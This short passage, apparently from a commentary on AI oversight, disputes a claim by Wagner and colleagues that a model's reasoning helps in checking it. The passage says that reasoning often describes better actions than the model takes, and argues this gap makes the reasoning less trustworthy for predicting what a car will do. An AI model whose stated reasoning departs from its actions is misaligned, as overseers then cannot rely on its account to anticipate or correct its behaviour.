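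Wagner and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning is more useful for checking the model than people commonly assume, because it usually describes better actions than the model takes. But this gap is a reason for someone who needs to know what the car is about to do to trust the reasoning less.
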